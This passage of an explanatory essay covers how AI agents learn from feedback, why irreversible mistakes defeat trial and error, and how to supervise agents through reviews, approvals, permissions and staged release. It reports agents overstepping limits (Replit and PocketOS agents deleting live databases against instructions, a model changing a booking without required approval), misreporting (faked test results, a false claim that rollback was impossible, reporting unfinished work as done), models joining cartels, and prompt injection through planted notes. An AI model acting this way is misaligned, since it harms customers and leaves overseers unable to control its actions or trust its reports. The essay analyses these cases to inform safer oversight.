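Yet models with the same goal behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 refused to join cartels that Opus 4.8 accepted. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion because it valued integrity more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning seemed to reflect fear of a penalty. In Project Vend, where Anthropic also told its agent to generate profits, the agent gave away discounts and sold goods at a loss. So the goal alone can't explain how an agent pursues it, and the values a model acquired in training must matter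 too.

Andon Labs believes that models misbehave in this way when their training environments reward them for it. That is consistent with agents learning to exploit faulty tests, but Vending-Bench 2 evaluates models only after training, so it can't show which part of training was responsible.

Clearer instructions might still help. TechRepublic describes a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A company could likewise forbid false claims to suppliers and require its agent to pay valid refunds.

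A developer who trained agents on the final bank balance would have a harder problem, because every refund would lower the reward. The developer could subtract a penalty for each valid request that the agent ignored. If a customer were owed $3, the agent would still do better by ignoring the request under a $2 penalty, but would do better by paying under a $4 penalty. The agent could learn to respond to either penalty, but the developer couldn't tell from its year-end balance how much an unpaid customer ought to matter.

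## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Trial and error depends on being able to correct a mistake and try again. A developer who sets the penalty for unpaid refunds too low can raise it and retrain the agent, but some actions make another attempt impossible.

An action is irreversible if nobody can afterwards restore the earlier situation, or one that the people affected would accept in its place. An action they can recover from by spending money or effort is still reversible. For example, the online shop can earn back $400 that its agent refunded by mistake, but no later work can restore the only record of who ordered what if the agent deletes it.

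An agent can't tell from a command alone how much harm it could do or whether that harm can be undone. Deleting a shop's order database is a nuisance if the shop backed it up an hour ago, but could ruin the shop if it has no backup.

### What the usual guarantees assume

Researchers often judge a learning method by its regret, the reward that a good reference policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. A method has a "no-regret" guarantee if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time.

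Suppose a well-run shop earns $100 a day, and an agent running it earns nothing for 30 days while it learns, then $100 a day. Its regret, the income it lost compared with running the shop well from the start, is $3,000. That averages $10 a day over 300 days and $1 a day over 3,000. If the agent instead destroys the business on day 30, it loses $100 on every later day too, and the average stays at $100 a day.

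*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by choosing, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some proofs assume that the agent can always return to any situation it has left, and others that someone periodically resets it to its starting point. A less obvious approach compares the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent whose mistake has trapped it where every action is equally bad still counts as acting optimally.

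### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents in environments where recovery from mistakes isn't guaranteed. The agents are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer program could describe, an agent's behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible from its current position. This is a weaker requirement than no regret, because earlier mistakes don't count against the agent.

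They prove that even this demand is dangerous. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, an asymptotically optimal agent will either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it, with probability 1. The proof has two steps:

1. The agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after a hundred disappointing tries. There is a possible environment that looks identical so far but gives maximum reward forever after try 101. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can never stop for good.
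2. If one of those courses of action has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, like the chance of finishing a long job without an error.

An agent can escape destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced real-world agent that could no longer harm itself would also have lost many other abilities.

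The main theorem for strongly optimal agents assumes that no course of action brings near-maximum reward forever, which is called the No Heaven assumption. An agent that had found such a course would have little left to gain and could stop exploring. The setting also has no resets, and the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

That last condition excludes most practical agents. A language model, for example, was trained on accounts of what happens when people delete databases, so it doesn't need to keep testing whether a deletion might turn out well. The theorem also describes behavior in the limit, with no time frame, so it doesn't predict that today's agents will destroy themselves. It does show that an agent exploring a dangerous world with no prior knowledge can't be guaranteed to be both safe and eventually optimal. An agent that stays safe by leaving some actions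 untested accepts a small chance of missing a much better outcome.

Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. However, it would have to evaluate a vast range of possible worlds at every step, which no real computer could do.

### What asking for help can guarantee

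Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for a guarantee that doesn't need this calculation. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. It can ask only what the mentor would do in this situation, and it then does the same. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the chance of getting through all T steps is

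μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μT

Small risks add up over many steps, so the agent has to keep its total risk low, and a low average risk per step isn't enough. In real life, the agent never observes the probability of a disaster, only whether one happened.

The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. This can happen when situations fall into many small groups, each with an unrelated right answer. The agent then learns nothing about the other groups by asking about one, so it has to guess about any it hasn't asked about.

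The second result is that one method brings both the extra risk and the rate of questions towards zero as the planned number of steps grows, provided the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows the policy that best matches the mentor's past answers, but occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. It also asks whenever its situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

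Leaving out constants and slower-growing terms, the limits are

extra risk compared with the mentor: T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of steps with a question: T^(−1/(4n+2))

Here n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If n is 1, making the job a thousand times longer cuts the limit on risk by 90% and the limit on the share of questions by 68%. If n is 10, the reductions are only 28% and 15%. Describing an office takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem guarantees little practical relief for the mentor, although a real agent might do better than these worst-case limits.

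The proof also depends on several assumptions. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. The agent must know in advance what kinds of policy the mentor might be following. Most importantly, advice has to carry over between similar situations, an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L · distance between x and x′

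Copying the mentor's answer from a nearby situation x′ can thus add only a little risk in situation x, with the amount limited by L. This assumption is reasonable for refunding a $40 lamp and a $41 lamp. It fails for two databases whose names differ by one word if one holds test data and the other holds the shop's entire order history. Describing the situations in a way that places these databases far apart can make the assumption hold, but then the agent must be able to recognise that distance.

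In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while needing less and less help, even without resets and with an unlimited number of possible situations. The proof still relies on the assumption about similar situations.

### Whether agents notice in time

In experiments with current models, whether agents risked an irreversible mistake depended heavily on what they could see. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation, when two reservations matched the request. When the search returned one reservation and a count of two, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never cancelled. When it returned only the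 first match, with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes a safe case from a dangerous one, it will act without asking equally often in both. Better judgement can't solve this problem, and a rule such as "ask when the situation is unfamiliar" gives no protection when a dangerous situation looks routine.

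Agents may also notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which the agent should carry out one and decline or question the other. The best of 17 models got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't make the new booking, which left the traveller with neither. These models are older than the newest ones Zhao and colleagues tested, so the success rate has probably improved.

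### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to show all proposed changes first. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. It also reportedly produced fake data and invented test results, according to the AI Incident Database's entry *SaaStr*.

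The agent then said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025).

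The second case began on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

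The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the rule covered only a milder version of what the agent did. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the mistake it described is the one that local generalization rules out.

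Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway also kept emergency backups at another site and had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware.

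Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the company hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to the backups.

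Both deletions caused harm, but the data was recovered because the agents hadn't destroyed every copy. The recovery wasn't due to the agents' care, since one wrongly believed that recovery was impossible and the other apparently believed that nothing important was at risk. Another developer lost data in July 2026 when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of what was lost, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.

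These are individual cases that reached the news, so we can't tell from them how often agents destroy data. Another case followed in November, when an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### Learning without paying for the error

In a simulation, an agent can delete a database repeatedly without hurting anyone, but resetting the database also hides how much worse a deletion is than an ordinary failure. Suppose a careful agent fixes 50% of bugs, while a reckless one fixes 60% but deletes the database 5% of the time. If every failure scores 0, training favors the reckless agent, 0.60 to 0.50. If a real deletion does as much harm as 20 repairs do good, the reckless agent's average should be 0.60 − 0.05 × 20, or −0.40. The developer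 can correct this by scoring a deletion as −20, but only if the simulation includes a database that can be deleted and the developer thought to check for deletion. Other differences between the simulation and real work would still be uncorrected.

A staging copy of the live system is usually more realistic, because it runs the same software on similar data. It protects the live system only if the agent can't reach that system from inside the copy. At PocketOS, a forgotten token gave the agent access, and the agent that Antipov describes confused the two systems. A copy also doesn't include the people the live system deals with. An agent can practise writing to suppliers, for example, but no real supplier will react to a mistaken order.

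**Backups** let an agent work on the real system and still recover everything except changes made since the last good copy. At 20 orders a day, the shop would lose at most 20 orders with a daily backup and about 1,800 with a three-month-old one. Backups can also fail. In October 2026 the makers of a Swedish reality show lost a finished season and had to edit it again from raw footage because the backup system had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources who blamed an AI agent. The broadcaster, TV4, denies this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

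Even a perfect backup restores only data, so it can't recall an email or make up for the Saturday the rental firms lost. Being able to undo an action may also make agents less careful. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a way to undo their actions, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted when a count showed a second match, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

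An agent can learn from someone else's disaster by training on a record of it or reading one before starting work. Such records are most useful for mistakes that people make often and describe well. Rare disasters may not appear in them. Even if 1,000 past deletions caused no disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases). At that rate, another 1,000 deletions would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster.

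Records also go out of date. A thousand safe deletions are little evidence that the next one will be safe if somebody has since moved the live data onto the same volume. The agent also shouldn't be the only one keeping records. In the Replit case, a log written by the agent might have included invented test results and a false statement that the data could not be recovered.

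## How such agents should be deployed and supervised

The six conditions for learning from feedback also work as questions to ask before giving an agent a job:

1. Has the agent met enough cases like these, including the rare ones?
2. How soon will anyone know whether it got a case right?
3. If something goes wrong, can anyone trace it to a particular decision?
4. Would work that passes the checks also satisfy the people who need it?
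5. How closely does the job resemble work the agent has already done well?
6. What is the worst mistake it could make, and could anyone undo it?

The answers often differ between parts of the same job, so an organisation can hand over some parts and keep others.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to pay its suppliers, who send about 200 invoices a month. Most of the work is comparing each invoice with the shop's order and the delivery note, and paying if the items, quantities and prices agree. These cases come up daily, a simple program can check the arithmetic, and each payment belongs to one invoice, so mistakes are easy to trace. If the agent pays $40 too much, the shop can deduct it from the next bill. Only the fourth question raises a doubt, because the documents may agree even if half the lamps arrived broken. The agent can do this part of the work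 alone while a person checks a sample.

Spotting an unusual supplier is harder. Suppose someone claiming to work for the lamp factory emails new bank details, and the next invoice shows the same account. The factory may have changed banks, or the email may come from a thief. One shop sees too few thefts for an agent to learn from, and thieves change their methods. The shop may not discover a theft until the real factory asks for its money weeks later, when the payment may be impossible to recover. The model's training data includes descriptions of invoice fraud, though, so it may still be good at noticing suspicious changes. The agent can hold the payment while a person phones the factory on the number already on file.

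False alarms cost little here. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the agent holds 95% of fraudulent invoices and 2% of genuine ones. It then holds about 21 of every 1,000 invoices, of which about 20 are genuine. Checking all 21 at $5 per phone call costs about $105, far less than losing one payment meant for the factory.

The shop also has unwritten exceptions. It pays the carpenter who makes its lamp stands on the day his invoice arrives, although the invoice allows 30 days, because he needs the money to buy timber. If an agent paid him on day 30, a matching program would not flag the payment. The first sign of trouble may be a late delivery two months later, and nobody would connect it with the payment. For the first few months, the agent should therefore only prepare payments, so the bookkeeper can correct them and explain why.

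Finally, suppose the shop has $10,000 and owes $14,000 on Friday: $8,000 to the factory, $3,000 to the carpenter and $3,000 to the electricity company. It can pay either the factory or the other two. The agent can work out the late fees, forecast next week's sales and set out the options. But how much the carpenter's difficulties should count is a value judgement, which the agent can't learn through practice. The owner has to decide, and can then give the agent a ranking to apply next time.

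### When a review is worth its cost

A person could check every payment, but that would use up much of the time the agent saves. As a simple rule, a review is worthwhile when

p · L · c > k

Here p is the probability that the agent has made an error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and k is the cost of one review.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of invoices, an error costs $500, the bookkeeper catches 80% of errors, and a review costs $5. A review then saves an average of 0.02 × $500 × 0.8, or $8, which is more than it costs. If an error costs only $50, a review saves an average of $0.80 and isn't worth doing. A review breaks even when an error costs $312.50, so the shop might send the bookkeeper every invoice on which a mistake could cost more than about $300.

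The rule is hard to apply when the error rate is unknown. After 100 invoices without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If an error would lose the shop $500, a review is then worth between nothing and $12. Reviews cost more than they save when the error rate is below 1.25%, and the shop would need about 240 invoices without an error to be confident of that. Because an unnoticed error looks like a success, someone has to check those invoices carefully, so the shop must pay for reviews before it can know whether it needs them.

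The rule can also give a bad answer when a loss is permanent. Suppose each invoice carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent sends the shop's entire $30,000 to a thief. The formula values a review at $2.40, less than its cost. But at 2,400 invoices a year, the chance of at least one such payment is 21% within a year and 70% within five. Averaging losses over many payments makes sense only if the shop survives to make them. The owner could include all the shop's future income in the loss, but nobody knows that figure. It is simpler to require a review of any action the shop couldn't recover from, regardless of the formula's result.

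### Checking the final state

A reviewer who reads only the agent's own report may approve work that never happened. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. The ThinkingBox test detects such failures by inspecting the records the agent leaves behind.

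As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a program then compares the database with the correct final version. The customer reveals some details only when asked. The agent may take any route, but it fails if a change is wrong or missing, or if it has changed something else as well. If cᵢ is 1 when check i passes and 0 when it fails, the verdict is

V = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₘ

A single failed check therefore makes the whole result 0.

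*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 models on 507 such tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Claude Opus 5 had the best average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 averaged almost the same, 65.4%, but Microsoft found that it completed only 25% of the tasks every time. A company that compared only the averages would miss this difference.

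Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as agents' failures were in earlier tests, so a company can test repeatedly to learn which tasks to delegate. But it needs to test its own kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69% of the time in retail but only 8% in car insurance. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with ordinary shopping. Retail also had the shortest rulebook, at 945 words compared with 1,747 to 3,684 in the other areas, which may have made its tasks easier.

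On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or a similar problem that the agent didn't recover from. Sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed a record successfully but made the wrong change. Many failed attempts ended normally, with no sign of trouble in the conversation.

The same check can serve as a reward. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval and told the traveller it was done. Microsoft then trained the model for 50 steps on tasks outside the test. After training, the model left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20 attempts, and its results on the whole test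 also improved.

| Qwen3.8-27B on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks completed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training nearly tripled the number of tasks the model always completed, without increasing the number it could complete at all. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing skills reliable. The trained model still failed at least once on 400 of the 507 tasks.

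According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), the researchers trained the model on 187 tasks that it had completed on some attempts and failed on others. The project's documentation describes the test tasks as new but from the same areas of work, and makes no claim about other areas. The gains from training may therefore be smaller in a company whose work is different.

A live system also has no correct final version to compare with, since someone would have to do the job to produce one. The shop can instead check general rules, such as that no invoice has two payments and every payment goes to an approved account. These rules would catch many expensive errors, but not a late payment to the carpenter. ThinkingBox also doesn't cover choices such as whom to pay first, because it excludes tasks with several defensible outcomes. In 477 of its 507 tasks, the check doesn't cover what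 the agent tells the customer either.

Agents can check their own results while they work. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs. Before acting, it inspects the relevant files and programs without changing anything. Each action on the desktop returns a report of success or failure, and the agent can read a saved file back from the disk instead of judging it from the screen. It completed 93.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work, 10.1 percentage points more than Anthropic's own agent did with the same model. The team didn't train the model, so the gain came from the surrounding software, which also manages the agent's context.

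### Approval before selected actions

If an agent pays a thief, checking the final state comes too late to prevent the payment. The shop can require approval before such actions, but people may stop reading the requests if there are too many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the coding agent Claude Code asks for approval by default before every file change and command, so a user can't start a large task and walk away.

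Users gradually give up manual approval of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

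Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many mistakes users missed.

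Other agents built on Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agents partly make up for the reduced oversight by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

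Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action without asking people to review very much. However, Claude classified each action on its own and couldn't see the customers' whole systems. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results before using them. An agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of actions that are hard to undo.

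It is hard to tell how carefully people read what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. People may be clicking "yes" out of habit, or most requests may be reasonable. If the invoice agent is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of its payments.

The shop could measure how often the bookkeeper catches errors by mixing some deliberately wrong invoices into the queue and stopping any that the bookkeeper misses before they are paid. If the bookkeeper catches 16 of 20, the estimate of c in the review formula is 80%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 56% to 94%. The test also gives the bookkeeper a reason to stay alert, since otherwise 49 of every 50 invoices would be correct.

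Another solution is to let software approve routine actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action for signs of danger, such as the deletion of many files, before allowing it to run. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. The classifier also suits some jobs better than others, because some harmful actions, such as a payment to a thief, look the same as harmless ones.

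### Limits, stages and updates

Permissions can limit the damage from errors that nobody catches. The shop could let the agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to $500 per invoice and $2,000 a day. The agent could not add a supplier or change a bank account. The bank or the payment software has to enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore or misread an instruction. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the live database with a token that its owners had created for a different purpose. A daily limit is especially useful because all of an agent's payments come from the same policy. If the agent misreads one supplier's new invoice format, it may make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier before anyone notices.

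In a staged release, the agent gets wider permissions after it does well under narrow ones. In a shop, for example, the agent first prepares payments while the bookkeeper makes them independently, and any differences reveal mistakes and unwritten exceptions. The shop can then write fixed procedures to handle these, and such procedures helped in Project Vend. Next, the agent might pay small invoices with approval, and later without it.

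The shop should decide in advance how much evidence each stage requires. For example, 300 payments without an error would give it 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 200 invoices a month, this would take a month and a half. But a good record with small invoices from regular suppliers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a large invoice from a new supplier. An exception that comes up once a year probably won't appear in the trial.

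The agent's stored notes also need review, since a wrong note can affect every later payment. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the carpenter immediately "until he gets his bank loan", the agent might record only that it should pay him immediately. Huawei's team deals with a similar problem by expanding every rule the agent quotes to the full paragraph it came from, which preserves any conditions. The shop could also give each note a source and an expiry date.

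Someone may plant a false note on purpose. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If an email with a false account number leads the agent to save a note about the factory's new bank, the note remains dangerous after the agent has finished with the email. A person should therefore approve any note that affects where money goes before the agent can use it.

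Some of the evidence from the trial may not apply to a new version of the model. In ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%. The shop should keep a private collection of past invoices, including any that an agent got wrong, and test every new version on them several times. Even then, a small decline is easy to miss. The shop would need to test each version on about 2,300 invoices, almost a year's supply, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. Cursor, which tests Composer before each release, has much more data.

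### How much autonomy to allow

Developers disagree about how freely agents should learn and act. Sutton and Javed want an agent's weights to keep changing after release, and Cursor already retrains Composer on users' reactions every few hours. An agent that keeps learning can adapt to needs its training environment left out. But frequent updates leave less time for testing, and the version a customer tested may no longer be in use.

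Microsoft puts more emphasis on control. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called for "humanist" systems that remain subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. Then, in September 2026, the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

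In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, extended the argument to companies that use AI. He proposed seven rules, including an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task (Constantin (2026), *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Nadella compares an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and advises companies to "trust the model the least". He also wants them to keep tamper-proof activity logs, commission independent audits and disclose failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*). He says they should not rely only on the model makers' assurances (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*).

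These positions are compatible in principle, since an agent can keep learning and still let a person stop it. But training has to treat interruptions carefully. If every interrupted task scores 0, training will strengthen whatever makes people less likely to interrupt, which could be better work or mistakes that are harder to see. Discarding interrupted tasks could similarly teach the agent to keep likely failures out of its training data, as discarding Composer's broken instructions did. This concern is theoretical, and none of the experiments described here tested it directly.

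An emergency brake is useful only if someone has time to use it. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. The shop could hold every payment until the next morning to give the owner time to cancel it. For most invoices, a day's delay would do no harm.

Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It thinks it matters more that people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene when necessary. Anthropic sells the agent it studied, so it has an interest in light rules. Its data do show that many users stop approving each step, but the data are weaker evidence that monitoring is an adequate replacement, especially outside software.

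### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

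The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Under its strictest rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

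These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into products from August 2, 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

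The stand-alone category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It could include an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that only pays a shop's suppliers. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence and training.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, so an organisation would still benefit from measuring how many errors they catch. The requirement to stop in a safe state is useful even for agents that the law doesn't cover. Suppose the owner stops the invoice agent after it has paid the factory but before it has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it may pay the same $8,000 again. The payment software could prevent this by giving each invoice a unique reference and refusing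 any second payment with the same reference.
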